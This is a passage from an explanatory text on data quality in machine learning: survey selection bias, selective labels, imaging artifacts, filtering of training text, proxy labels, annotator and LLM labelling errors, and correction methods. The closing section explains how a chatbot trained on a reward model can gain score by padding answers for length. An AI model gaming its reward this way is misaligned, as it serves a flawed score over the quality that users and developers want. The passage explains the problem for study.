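ρ = 0.17/(31.9 × 0.49) = 0.011

A correlation of 0.011 sounds negligible. But if 77 per cent of respondents were vaccinated when the true share was 60 per cent, the survey had reached 192,500 of the 153 million vaccinated adults and 57,500 of the 102 million others. That is 1.26 people per thousand against 0.56, so vaccinated adults were more than twice as likely to take part. The correlation is tiny only because almost nobody in either group answered. (This assumes that people reported their vaccination correctly. Otherwise ρ also absorbs the errors in their answers.)

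A truly random sample of about 8 people would be about as accurate. The mean squared error of such a sample is roughly σ²/*m* for *m* people, and setting this equal to 0.17² gives *m* = 0.24/0.0289, or about 8. Bradley and colleagues estimated that the survey's effective sample size was below 10 in April.

More answers do not necessarily reduce the error, even though the term √((*N* − *n*)/*n*) in the identity falls as *n* rises. If Facebook had sent twice as many invitations and each group had responded at the same rate as before, the survey would have had 500,000 answers, 77 per cent of them from vaccinated people, and the same error of 17 points. The square root would have fallen to 22.6, but ρ would have risen from 0.011 to 0.015 and cancelled the gain.

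In a simple random sample, ρ is typically around 1/√*N*, which is 0.00006 for American adults. In the mid-May Axios–Ipsos round, ρ was 0.00017, a little under three times the random-sample value, while Delphi–Facebook's was about 170 times that value. By this measure, the Axios–Ipsos round's 1,000 answers were about as accurate as a random sample of 136 people. This was one of the survey's less accurate rounds. In 10 of the survey's 11 rounds, the 95 per cent confidence interval contained the CDC's figure.

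### From averages to predictions

Meng's identity is about estimating an average, but most models predict individual cases, and a sample with the wrong mix of people does not always bias those predictions. Suppose graduates are more likely to answer a survey, but the people who answer are typical of others with the same level of education. A model that uses education as an input can then learn the right vaccination rate for each level, even if the sample contains far too many graduates. It will go wrong if the people who answer differ from those who don't in ways the inputs don't capture. A model too simple to fit every group will also tend to fit the overrepresented ones best.

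The identity applies directly to a model's test score. Accuracy is the average of a quantity that is 1 for each correct prediction and 0 for each wrong one, so a huge but self-selected test set can give a very precise but very wrong estimate.

Adding unrepresentative training data can help or hurt a model. In *The Data Addition Dilemma*, Shen, Raji and Chen (2024) studied models that predict which intensive-care patients will die. They used data from 12 American hospitals, with 1,500 patients from each for training and 400 for testing. Their main measure was the AUC, the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to one who survived. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.

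| Training data for a simple model (logistic regression) | AUC on patients of hospital 199 |
|---|---|
| Hospital 199 only | 0.842 |
| Hospital 199 and the three most similar hospitals | 0.855 |
| Hospital 199 and the three least similar hospitals | 0.826 |
| Hospital 199 and a mixture from all the others | 0.842 |

To measure similarity, Shen and colleagues trained a second model to tell two hospitals' records apart. The harder this was, the more similar they considered the hospitals. The measure had a correlation of only −0.30 with how well a model trained at one hospital worked at another, but comparing patients' age, sex and race gave no significant correlation.

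These results reflect the trade-off between bias and variance. Extra patients reduce variance, but patients from a different kind of hospital can add bias, and either effect can be larger. At hospital 73, a model trained on hospital 199's patients did better by 0.06 than one trained on hospital 73's own. Only 1.9 per cent of hospital 73's patients died, which would leave about 28 deaths in a training set of 1,500. Random error was therefore probably the bigger problem there. For another hospital, a neural network improved slightly even with data from the three least similar hospitals.

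So although more of the same unrepresentative data could not improve the Delphi–Facebook vaccine survey's estimate, unrepresentative data can improve a predictor that has too few examples. However, the differences for hospital 199 are small and come from a single prediction task. The overall score can also improve while predictions get worse for some patients. Adding the three most similar hospitals reduced accuracy in hospital 199's worst-served group from 75 to 50 per cent, although that group may have been too small for a reliable estimate.

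### Outcomes that an earlier decision hides

Sometimes the people in a sample are there because someone has already made a prediction about them. If a judge keeps a defendant in jail before trial, nobody finds out whether that person would have offended if released. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. As De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018) explain in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, a model trained on such records estimates P(*Y* | *X*, *D* = 1), the probability of the outcome among people with features *X* for whom the decision, such as release, made the outcome observable. The user usually wants P(*Y* | *X*), the probability among everyone with those features.

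The default rate in a bank's records can be much lower than the rate would be if the bank lent to every applicant. Suppose 1,000 people with low incomes apply for loans. Of these, 200 have a relative who will help with the payments, and 5 per cent of this group would default. Among the other 800, 30 per cent would default. Loan officers learn about the relatives in conversation but don't record it, and they lend only to the 200. In the bank's records, 5 per cent of low-income borrowers default, and a model trained on those records will predict 5 per cent for every low-income applicant. The true figure for all 1,000 is (10 + 240)/1,000, or 25 per cent. If the bank then replaces its loan officers with the model, it will lend to people whom the officers had good reason to refuse.

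De-Arteaga and colleagues studied a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which receives more than 15,000 calls a year. Call workers decide which reports to investigate. The data covered 83,311 reports with more than 800 variables each, and the outcome of interest was whether authorities removed the child from home within two years. The researchers could observe that outcome only for the investigated reports.

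### Marks left by instruments

A sample can contain the right people and still mislead if the equipment recorded them differently. Mikołajczyk-Bareła and Grochowski describe a team, led by Maciej Bobowicz, that was training a model to find breast cancer in mammograms. The results were surprisingly good, so the team looked more closely at the images. In some, a misaligned collimator, the part of an X-ray machine that shapes the beam, had left white pixels near the edge. Radiologists often ignore such marks, but in this dataset they appeared only in images from cancer patients and added about 7 percentage points to the model's accuracy.

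The likely cause was how the team gathered the images. Cancer is rare, so the cancer images covered a wider range of years, which probably included periods when the collimator was misaligned. In a clinic, a misaligned collimator would mark the images of healthy women too, and the model might then raise false alarms.

Combining collections from different places can have a similar effect. In *Problems and shortcuts in deep learning for screening mammography*, Tsue, Mombourquette and colleagues (2023) trained a model on American and British mammograms. Its AUC was 0.838 on the American test images and 0.892 on the British ones, but 0.945 on the two combined. Only 0.9 per cent of the American screening exams showed cancer, against 31.4 per cent of the British ones, because the British collection included extra cancers by design. The model had learned to give British images higher scores. In the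 combined test, about 77 per cent of the pairs that determine the AUC compare a British woman with cancer to an American woman without it, so recognising the country is often enough to rank them correctly.

Tsue and colleagues then trained a model on equal numbers of cancers and equal numbers of cancer-free exams from each country. The combined AUC fell to 0.920, but the AUCs within each country rose to 0.861 and 0.918. The first model had scored higher on the combined data despite performing worse in both countries. Even the labels printed on a mammogram to show the side and angle helped predict cancer. A model given only these labels, with the breast removed from the image, reached an AUC of 0.691 on the American data, where images without labels were about twice as likely to show cancer.

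Photographs of skin lesions have the same problem. Doctors take them through a dermatoscope, a magnifying device whose round lens often leaves dark corners or a black frame. *Toward Artifact-Free Dermoscopy* (2026) reports that these are pervasive in ISIC 2019, a widely used collection of 25,331 images. *Targeted Data Augmentation for bias mitigation* (2023) summarises earlier research which found that frames are correlated with malignant lesions and ruler marks with benign ones. Mikołajczyk-Bareła and Grochowski cite an experiment in which models trained on images with the lesion removed were about as accurate as those trained on the originals. A high score on such data is therefore weak evidence that a model can recognise cancer.

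A mark misleads a model in this way only if it is more common with one label than with another. The best prevention is to photograph healthy and sick people with the same equipment over the same period. When the images already exist, researchers can crop out the marks or make them equally common in both classes. *Dermoscopic Dark Corner Artifacts Removal* (2023) describes adding artificial dark corners to training images that had none. The model then recognised harmless lesions better in a test on 4,124 images with dark corners, probably because it had learned to ignore the corners.

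Equipment can also change after the data are collected. According to *Impact of Different Mammography Systems on Artificial Intelligence Performance*, a software upgrade to mammography machines tripled the share of women a commercial AI system would have recalled for further tests. Adjusting the system's decision threshold lowered the share from 47.7 to 13.0 per cent.

### Filtering text for language models

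Developers of large language models collect much of their text from the web, then filter out pornography, abuse and low-quality pages. Each filter is another stage of selection, and it can remove writing by or about some groups more often than others.

In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) searched 12 collections of training text for African American Language, a variety of English with its own grammatical rules that many African Americans speak. It appeared in only 0.007 per cent of documents in one general collection, and in no more than 0.18 per cent in any collection. The developers of C4, a well-known collection, had filtered it with a list of forbidden words. The published counts imply that this list removed about 37 per cent of the documents classed as African American Language, compared with about 8 per cent of all documents. Of the 16 automated filters the researchers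 also tested, 13 were more likely to remove African American Language than the variety of English associated with white Americans.

But the classifier that found these documents was unreliable. It had been developed on tweets, and when native speakers checked a sample from C4, they recognised features of African American Language in only 23 per cent of the texts the classifier was most confident about. Many of the others were lists of search terms or musicians' names. The test of the 16 filters used texts on which the classifier was at least 80 per cent confident, though from a different collection. Some filters may therefore have been removing junk, as their designers intended. The comparison probably exaggerates how often the filters reject real African American Language, but the classifier's errors do not as easily explain the low share in every collection.

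*Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) audits four filters on sentences from Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages. Two are word lists, one of slurs (Hatebase) and the other of sexual vocabulary (Shutterstock). The other two, Dolma and HateBERT, are classifiers trained to detect toxic or abusive language. The paper compares how often each filter flagged sentences that mention people's gender or region of origin.

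The sexual vocabulary list showed the largest differences. It flagged 76.8 per cent of sentences mentioning transgender people and 48.5 per cent of those mentioning cisgender (non-transgender) people. The figures were 61.4 per cent for women, 47.3 per cent for men and 99.3 per cent for Central Americans. The other filters did not show the same pattern. The slur list flagged sentences about transgender people less often than those about cisgender people (3.5 against 5.7 per cent), and the two classifiers flagged 8.1 and 0.4 per cent of sentences about Central Americans.

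These percentages cover only sentences that at least one of the four filters had flagged, so they are hard to interpret. Suppose the sexual vocabulary list flags 50 sentences about each of two groups, while the slur list flags another 50 about the first group and 10 about the second. The sexual vocabulary list then accounts for 50 per cent of the flagged sentences about the first group and 83 per cent of those about the second, even though it flagged the same number about each. As with Berkson's hospital patients, how cases enter the sample can create a difference between groups. The audit therefore can't show what share of all web text about each group the filters would remove.

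Stranisci and colleagues also asked two people to read 500 of the sentences and decide which to remove. The readers would have kept 88.5 per cent of the text that the filters flagged. In one example, the Dolma classifier had flagged a description of how doctors examine warts. The result is good evidence that the filters remove some useful text, but 88.5 per cent is not a reliable estimate of how often they are wrong. Both readers were linguistics students interning on the project, and the sample deliberately included many sentences on which the automated systems disagreed. The two agreed moderately with each other, scoring 0.46 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

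### Random samples, weights and outside checks

The most dependable way to avoid selection error is probability sampling, in which everyone in the target population has a known, nonzero chance of selection. In a simple random sample, ρ is so small that it cancels the effect of a large population. But probability sampling requires a complete list of the population, and most of the people selected have to take part. The Axios–Ipsos survey, with a response rate of about 50 per cent, came closer to these conditions than the larger surveys did.

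If the sample already exists, researchers can try to correct it with weights. Cortes, Mohri and colleagues (2008), in *Sample Selection Bias Correction Theory*, give the weight for a case with recorded features *x* as

weight = P(selected)/P(selected | *x*)

Suppose a town has 600 people without a degree, 40 per cent of them vaccinated, and 400 with a degree, 70 per cent of them vaccinated, so 52 per cent of the town is vaccinated. A survey gets answers from 10 per cent of the people without a degree and 40 per cent of those with one, or 220 people in all.

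| | No degree | Degree | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers | 60 | 160 | 220 |
| Vaccinated | 24 | 112 | 136 (62%) |
| Weight | 0.22/0.10 = 2.2 | 0.22/0.40 = 0.55 | |
| Weighted answers | 132 | 88 | 220 |
| Weighted vaccinated | 52.8 | 61.6 | 114.4 (52%) |

The weights restore the correct figure because they exactly undo the difference in the chance of selection. To train a model, the team multiplies each example's contribution to the training error by its weight. Weighting increases variance because a few heavily weighted answers matter more. The 220 weighted answers give an estimate about as precise as 143 equally weighted ones would. In practice, researchers have to estimate the weights, and Cortes and colleagues show that errors in these estimates can carry through to the trained model.

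Weighting fails if selection depends on something that nobody recorded. Suppose the 60 people without a degree who answered include 36 vaccinated people instead of 24, because vaccinated people were more willing to talk about the subject. The weights stay the same, and the estimate becomes (36 × 2.2 + 61.6)/220, or 64 per cent. The weighted sample has the right proportion of graduates, but the estimate is 12 points too high. Something like this probably happened to Household Pulse, which adjusted for education and race but was still 14 points off. In the loan example, the unrecorded fact was that a relative would help with the payments.

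Weighting also fails if a group is missing altogether. The formula divides by the group's chance of selection, which is zero, and there are no records to weight. De-Arteaga and colleagues think this is common with selective labels. In New Hampshire, for instance, people charged with murder may be ineligible for release before trial, so weighting can't show how they would have behaved if released.

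For such cases the researchers propose using the experts' decisions as labels. If call workers almost never investigate a certain kind of report, the model treats those reports as ones that would not have led to a child's removal. The researchers then weight the remaining cases. On the county's real data this made almost no difference to overall performance, because call workers rarely screened out a report with near certainty. The researchers also built a partly artificial dataset in which call workers confidently and correctly screened out many low-risk reports. There, a model trained only on investigated reports did badly on the others, and tests that used only investigated reports did not reveal the problem. The method depends on the experts being right when they agree, because the model will learn any prejudice they share.

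A bank can also approve a small random share of the applicants it would normally refuse, and see how they repay. If it approves 2 per cent of them, each one represents 50 such applicants in the data. The bank will probably lose money on some of these loans, and a court could hardly release murder suspects at random to collect similar data.

Proving that a dataset is representative takes outside information, even when the sample is large and the weights are good. The CDC's count provided this information for the vaccine surveys, although late reports could change its early figures by about 5 per cent, and some states, including Texas, did not supply the ages of the people vaccinated. From June 2021 another survey, AP–NORC, adjusted its results to match the CDC's count. This removed the error in its vaccination figure by design, but the count could no longer serve as an independent test of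 that survey, and the survey's other answers could still be wrong.

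## Choosing and assigning labels

Even a perfectly representative sample can be labeled badly. The team may choose a label that does not measure what it wants to know, as when a bank counts a loan as a success even though the borrower went without heating to repay it. Or the label may be sensible, but the people or programs that assign it get some examples wrong. More careful record-keeping can correct wrong entries, but it can't fix a label that measures the wrong thing.

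### A health score trained on spending

American health systems run care management programmes that offer patients with complex needs dedicated nurses and extra appointments. Places are expensive, so many health systems use commercial software to choose the patients. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million people a year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one of the largest, using the records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at an academic hospital. The hospital automatically put forward patients at or above the 97th percentile of risk and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

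The developers had trained the software to predict each patient's medical costs over the coming year, and it did this about equally well for Black and white patients. But Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score.

| | Black patients | White patients |
|---|---|---|
| Average cost at the median score | $5,147 | $4,995 |
| Average cost in the top 5 per cent of scores | $35,541 | $34,059 |
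| Active chronic conditions at the 97th percentile | 4.8 | 3.8 |

This happened because the health system spent an average of $1,801 a year less on Black patients than on white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Everyone in the study had insurance, but poorer patients can still find it hard to travel to a clinic or take time off work. Obermeyer and colleagues also cite evidence that distrust of the health system and doctors' attitudes reduce the care Black patients receive. The software did not use race as an input, but its predictions could still reflect these differences, because anything that predicts low spending also predicts the effects of poor access to care.

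To see how much the label mattered, the researchers trained three new models on the same hospital's data, changing only what each one predicted. They then looked at the patients each model placed at or above the 97th percentile.

| Label | Black patients in the top group | Share of all costs in the top group | Share of all active chronic conditions in the top group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
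| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Changing the label from total cost to chronic conditions nearly doubled the share of Black patients. The more widely quoted rise, from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent, comes from a simulation rather than a retrained model. The researchers repeatedly replaced a healthier white patient just above the cut-off with a sicker Black patient just below it, until the patients being swapped were equally ill. The simulation shows how large the disparity was.

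Doctors corrected very little of the error. Black patients made up 19.2 per cent of those who joined the programme. They would have made up 18.3 per cent if the hospital had picked at random among patients with similar scores, and 29.2 per cent if it had picked the patients with the worst predicted health.

The software's manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and confirmed the problem. By one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. The researchers then suggested a new label that combined predicted health with predicted cost, which reduced the excess by 84 per cent, to 7,758.

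The number of chronic conditions is also a proxy. A disease enters the records only after a doctor has diagnosed it, so if Black patients have less access to doctors, the count probably understates how ill they are. It therefore helps that the researchers also compared test results. At the same risk score, Black patients had higher blood pressure and more severe diabetes. Neither the count nor the test results measure how much the programme would help each patient. The health systems assumed that the patients with the greatest needs would benefit most.

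### Checking what a label stands for

The health software predicted its label well, so it would have passed an ordinary test. Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, recommend checks that social scientists use on measurements of things they can't observe directly. *Construct reliability* means that a measurement gives similar results when the thing it measures has not changed, which corresponds roughly to low variance. *Construct validity* means that the measurement captures the intended construct, which corresponds roughly to a lack of statistical bias. Validity is always a matter of degree, so Jacobs and Wallach break it down into seven aspects. The table lists their main check on reliability first, followed by these seven aspects.

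| Check | What the builder does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Test–retest reliability | Measure again when nothing should have changed | A respected New York teacher scored 6 out of 100 for effectiveness one year and 96 the next |
| Face validity | See whether the results look plausible | A chief executive should have a higher socioeconomic status than a barista |
| Content validity | Compare what the construct includes with what the label records | Arrest records include false arrests and omit most undetected crime |
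| Convergent validity | Compare with an established measure of the same construct | A teacher received a low score despite excellent reviews from her principal, colleagues and pupils' parents |
| Discriminant validity | Look for signs that the label also measures something else | Health costs reflect access to care as well as illness |
| Predictive validity | Test against related facts that the measure did not use | Black and white patients with similar predicted costs differed in health |
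| Hypothesis validity | See whether the measure supports well-established findings | Low income should go with worse health, though students from wealthy families are an exception |
| Consequential validity | Consider what happens when people act on the results | Sicker patients miss out on extra care |

Some of these checks take little work. Britain's Universal Credit benefit system added up each claimant's wages over a one-month period that began when they applied. Someone paid £1,000 on 30 March and £1,000 on 29 April could have both payments counted in one month and lose benefits because the system treated their monthly income as £2,000. The developers could have found the fault by recalculating each claimant's income with several different start dates.

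Comparing a label with another measure is useful only if that measure doesn't have the same fault. COMPAS scores would probably agree with those of other tools that use arrests as a proxy for crime, but that agreement wouldn't show how well any of them predicts crime itself. A bank that uses late payment as a proxy for unaffordable debt could check that label by calling a few hundred borrowers, including some who have never missed a payment, and asking whether they have cut back on food or heating to make their payments.

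### Mistakes that annotators share

Once a team has settled on a label, it often pays people, called annotators, to read or look at each example and assign one. Whether their mistakes do lasting damage depends on how those mistakes are distributed. Suppose annotators decide whether comments are abusive and give the wrong answer 20 per cent of the time, whatever the comment contains. If *p* is the true share of abusive comments among those of a certain kind, the share that annotators label abusive is

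0.8*p* + 0.2(1 − *p*) = 0.2 + 0.6*p*

This is above one half exactly when *p* is. With enough examples, a model that chooses the more common label for each kind of comment will therefore still be right. But scattered mistakes don't necessarily cancel in a total. If 10 per cent of all comments are abusive, the annotators will label 26 per cent of them abusive, because there are many more harmless comments to mislabel.

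Labeling mistakes that consistently affect one kind of comment harm the model more than random mistakes do. If annotators usually mistake friendly teasing in an unfamiliar dialect for abuse, the model learns to make the same mistake.

Teams often judge labels by how well annotators agree, and a common measure of this is Cohen's kappa. It compares the observed agreement with the agreement expected if each annotator had assigned labels at random in the same proportions:

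kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement)/(1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two annotators each read 1,000 comments. Both call 280 abusive and 640 harmless, and they disagree about the other 80, each calling 40 of those abusive. They agree on 92 per cent of the comments. Each calls 320 abusive in total, so chance agreement is 0.32² + 0.68² = 0.565, and kappa is (0.92 − 0.565)/(1 − 0.565) = 0.82. Most researchers would consider that very good.

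Now suppose 100 of the 280 comments that both annotators called abusive were friendly teasing. Kappa is still 0.82, because the formula uses only the annotators' answers. If both had judged those 100 comments correctly, they would have agreed on 180 abusive and 740 harmless comments. Chance agreement would then be 0.22² + 0.78² = 0.657, and kappa would fall to 0.77 even though the annotators were more accurate.

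Adding annotators has the same limitation. If three people each make independent mistakes on 10 per cent of comments, a majority vote is wrong on only 2.8 per cent. But if all three misread a dialect in the same way, the vote repeats their mistake. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) describes a statistical method from 1979 that estimates each annotator's reliability together with the true labels. It can identify one unusually strict annotator by comparison with the rest, but it can't distinguish a mistake that everyone makes from a true label. Finding that kind of mistake takes someone with different knowledge, such as a speaker of the dialect.

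Mistakes that annotators share often start with their instructions. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) is an audit of a well-known collection of 400,000 labelled documents, whose creators never specified the boundaries between its categories. The audit found frequent errors that ran in the same direction in all three parts of the data, including the test set. Even a small addition to the instructions can change the labels. In an experiment published in 2019 by Maarten Sap and colleagues, annotators were less likely to call a tweet offensive if they were told it was probably in African American English.

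Annotators' backgrounds and beliefs also affect the labels they choose. Sap and colleagues reported in 2022 that people who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic and more likely to rate African American English as toxic. Hiring more annotators from the same pool would not remove such a pattern. Recruiting people who know the kind of language they are judging helps. Keeping every annotator's answer along with the final label also helps, because it makes it possible to look for differences between groups later.

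Some of those differences reflect legitimate readings of the same text, which *From Ground Truth to Measurement* notes is often the case on subjects such as hate speech. A team then has to decide whose judgement to predict. Whether most adults would find a text offensive and whether the people it describes would find it offensive are different constructs, and a majority vote measures neither unless the annotators represent the relevant group.

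### Finding wrong labels with a model

Checking every label by hand is expensive, so researchers have looked for ways to find the doubtful ones automatically. *Confident Learning* (Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang, 2019) describes a popular method that compares each label with a model's predictions.

Suppose a collection has 1,000 pictures labelled "fox" and 3,000 labelled "dog". The method first splits the pictures into, say, four parts. It trains a model on three parts and uses it to predict label probabilities for the fourth, then repeats this until every picture has out-of-sample probabilities, meaning probabilities from a model that did not train on that picture. The method uses these because a model can memorise the labels of pictures it trained on, even wrong ones.

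Next, the method calculates a threshold for each class, the average probability the model gives that class across the pictures labelled with it. Suppose it is 0.6 for foxes and 0.8 for dogs. If a picture labelled "fox" gets a probability of 0.85 for dog and 0.15 for fox, it passes only the dog threshold, so the method counts it as a probable dog. A picture with 0.55 for fox and 0.45 for dog passes neither threshold, so the method leaves it out. If a picture passes more than one threshold, the method picks the class with the highest probability. Separate thresholds keep the method from counting every doubtful fox as a dog when the model is overconfident about dogs.

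The counts go into a table of given labels against probable true labels.

| Given label | Counted as fox | Counted as dog | Left out | Scaled estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fox (1,000) | 720 | 80 | 200 | 900 foxes, 100 dogs |
| Dog (3,000) | 20 | 1,980 | 1,000 | 30 foxes, 2,970 dogs |

The last column scales each row up to the full number of pictures with that label, which gives an estimate of 130 wrong labels, or about 3 per cent. A reviewer can examine the 80 and 20 pictures in the cells where the labels disagree, starting with those where the model assigns the given label a much lower probability than the alternative. A program can instead delete all 100 without review and train a new model on the rest.

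Northcutt and colleagues used the method on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and estimated that 645 pictures of missiles had the broader label "projectile". The method also helped them find two classes for the same kind of swimsuit. No annotator could label those pictures consistently, so the remedy is to merge the classes.

The method assumes that every fox is equally likely to be mislabelled as a dog, whatever the picture looks like. Suppose instead that annotators mistake white arctic foxes for dogs. If they do so 20 per cent of the time, a good model will give a typical arctic fox a probability of about 0.8 for fox, and the method can flag the wrong labels. If they do so 90 per cent of the time, the model will give it about 0.9 for dog. The method then accepts the wrong labels and flags the few correct ones as errors, so deleting the flagged pictures would leave only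 arctic foxes labelled as dogs.

Similarly, models trained on RVL-CDIP's labels learned the mistaken conventions and predicted them with high confidence, so the auditors had to rely on human review. In one of their main experiments, Northcutt and colleagues changed labels at random according to class alone, which guaranteed that the assumption held. *An Adaptive Data cleaning Framework for Noisy Label Detection* (2026) adds that training on wrong labels makes a model's probabilities less trustworthy, and the method depends on those probabilities. The method's results are best treated as a list of labels to check, and a short list doesn't show that the remaining labels are correct.

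Another approach is to assume something about the true labels. In *Identifying and Correcting Label Bias in Machine Learning*, Jiang and Nachum (2019) assume that these labels satisfy a chosen fairness criterion, and that a prejudiced labeller stayed as close to them as possible while favouring one group. They prove that training on the biased labels with more weight on some examples is then equivalent to training on the true labels, apart from a change in how often each kind of example appears.

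For instance, suppose 100 of 1,000 people in one group, or 10 per cent, are labelled qualified in a firm's records, compared with 20 per cent in the other group. If the true rate is 20 per cent in both groups, each person labelled qualified in the first group should count 2.25 times as much as each one labelled unqualified, since 225/(225 + 900) = 0.2. But the firm can't tell from its records whether the true rates are equal. In the hospital study, Black patients had an average of 1.90 active chronic conditions and white patients 1.20, so forcing the labels to show equal need would have understated Black patients' needs.

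### Labels from language models

Researchers now often use large language models to annotate data, since they can label a million texts at little cost. According to *Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition* (2026), these models match or beat paid online annotators on many fairly objective tasks, such as finding names in a text. But when one model labels every text, its labeling tendencies affect the whole dataset, as a single annotator's would.

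Suppose a political scientist uses a model to find the sentences in two parties' manifestos that criticise the government. The true share is 30 per cent for both. The model finds 90 per cent of the critical sentences in each manifesto, but it wrongly flags 5 per cent of the other sentences from party A and 15 per cent of those from party B, perhaps because it has learned to associate opposition parties with criticism. Its overall accuracy is 90 per cent. It labels 30.5 per cent of party A's sentences and 37.5 per cent of party B's as critical, a difference of 7 points when the true difference is zero. With 100 sentences from each party, the standard error of the difference is 6.7 points, so the researcher would probably attribute the difference to chance. With 10,000 from each, the standard error is 0.67 points, so the false difference would look certain.

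Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, measured how often such errors change a study's conclusion. By "hacking" they mean choosing a model or wording that produces a wrong conclusion, whether by accident or on purpose. They collected 37 annotation tasks from 21 datasets used in social science and had 18 language models produce 13 million labels. They then tested 2,361 hypotheses about differences between groups of texts, once with the human labels and once with each set of model labels, and compared which differences were statistically significant.

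| | GPT-4o | Llama-3.2-1B (a very small model) | Random labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found a difference where human labels showed none | 26.3% | 25.8% | 8.0% |
| Missed a difference that human labels showed | 31.7% | 59.1% | 93.0% |
| Found a significant difference in the wrong direction | 4.3% | 15.7% | 4.3% |
| Overall risk of a wrong conclusion | 31.2% | 50.3% | 52.6% |

The overall figure gives equal weight to hypotheses with and without a real difference. For GPT-4o it is (26.3 + 31.7 + 4.3)/2 = 31.15. By this measure, the smallest models did barely better than random labels.

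Labels that scored well could still lead to wrong conclusions. On one task, some labels with a weighted F1 (a standard accuracy measure) of 93 per cent did so half the time. Agreement between human annotators did not predict the risk of a wrong conclusion either. A researcher who wanted a particular answer could usually get it by trying different models and prompts. For 94.4 per cent of the hypotheses where human labels showed no difference, at least one combination produced a significant difference.

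Part of the 31 per cent comes from the convention that a result is significant if its *p*-value is below 0.05. If human labels give a *p*-value of 0.04 and model labels give 0.06, the two results count as contradictory, even if the estimated differences are almost the same. False positives became much more common close to that threshold, reaching nearly 70 per cent, but Baumann and colleagues also found many wrong conclusions far from it. Even when GPT-4o's labels led to the correct conclusion that there was a difference, the estimate of its size was off by an average of 40 per cent.

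The models in the study date from 2024 and 2025, and current ones are much more capable. Error rates are probably lower now because larger models generally did better, although the gains were already shrinking. For Llama models, the risk fell from 36.6 per cent with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to 31.6 per cent with 70 billion.

Recent research still finds errors that run in one direction. *Two Wrongs, No Right* (2026) reports that some language models are too lenient, which can make an online community look safer than it is, while others lean towards neutral answers, which can make public opinion look less divided. Changing models halfway through a project could therefore reverse its conclusion. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) found that ambiguous definitions and cues about prestige each shifted labels by 12 to 13 points, and that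 context effects reached 69 to 85 points. If a model rates prestigious firms higher for the same words, a study of whether prestige matters will find an effect that the annotation created.

### Correcting the total with a few expert labels

Researchers can keep most of the benefit of cheap labels if experts also label a small random sample. Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues published one way of doing this in 2023, under the name *prediction-powered inference*. For a simple average, it is

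corrected estimate = average of the model's labels for all texts + average of (expert label − model label) in the sample

Suppose a language model reads 100,000 posts and labels 38 per cent of them hostile. Experts then label 500 of the posts, chosen at random. In this sample the model labelled 200 posts hostile and the experts labelled 160 hostile, because the model wrongly flagged 60 posts and missed 20. The average correction is (160 − 200)/500, or −8 percentage points, which lowers the estimate for all 100,000 posts from 38 to 30 per cent.

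The experts' labels alone would have given 160/500, or 32 per cent. The corrected figure is lower because the sample happened to contain slightly too many posts that the model labelled hostile, 40 per cent compared with 38 per cent of all the posts. The corrected figure is also more precise, with a 95 per cent margin of error of about 3.4 points, compared with 4.1 for the expert labels alone. Reducing the margin to 3.4 points without the model would have taken about 700 expert labels.

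The gain depends on how often the model agrees with the experts. If the model and the experts had disagreed on 25 of the 500 posts instead of 80, the margin would have been about 2 points. If they disagreed on more than about a fifth of posts, the simple formula would be less precise than ignoring the model. Some versions of the method therefore give the model's labels less weight when they are poor.

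*Design-based supervised learning*, developed by Naoki Egami and colleagues, uses the same idea and extends it to analyses such as regressions. It creates a corrected label for each text:

corrected label = model label + (expert label − model label)/(chance of selection)

The second part applies only to texts that the experts labelled. In the example, the chance of selection is 500/100,000, or 0.005, so each error found in the sample counts 200 times to account for errors in the unchecked texts. Averaging the corrected labels again gives 30 per cent. The researcher can also have the experts check more of the difficult texts, provided that every text has a known chance of selection above zero. If the experts checked only posts that the model labelled with low confidence, they would miss the errors it made with high confidence.

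Baumann and colleagues tested this method and a related one called confidence-driven inference. Without a correction, analyses that mixed some human labels with the model's still found false differences in 30 to 38 per cent of cases, although the statistical test should allow only 5 per cent. Confidence-driven inference brought this down to the intended level with as few as 100 human labels. But the corrected analyses missed more real differences than the uncorrected ones, by up to 60 percentage points. A sample of 100 labels is often too small to distinguish a modest difference from chance.

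On average, the most reliable approach in the study was to use 1,000 human labels and discard the model's, but even this led to wrong conclusions about 20 per cent of the time. That ranking depends on how accurate the models were, and the corrected estimate becomes more attractive when a model agrees with experts more often. All of these methods also assume that the experts are right. If the experts share the model's mistake, the average difference between the two sets of labels is zero, and the correction leaves the error in place.

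### People's preferences as labels

Developers of chatbots also need labels for something much vaguer than hostility, namely whether an answer is good. They usually show people two answers to the same request and ask which is better. They then train a second model, called a reward model, to predict the choices, and train the chatbot to write answers that it scores highly. A common formula for the reward model is

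chance that people prefer answer A = 1/(1 + e^(score of B − score of A))

Suppose people choose the longer of two equally good answers 60 per cent of the time. To predict this, the reward model must score the longer answer ln(0.6/0.4), or 0.41 points, higher. The chatbot can then gain those points by padding its answers. A padded answer that is otherwise 0.3 points worse would still be chosen slightly more than half the time.

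Prasann Singhal and colleagues reported in 2023 that longer answers accounted for much of the improvement in reward scores in the training runs they studied. A longer answer may contain something useful, so the error is the credit an answer receives for length alone.

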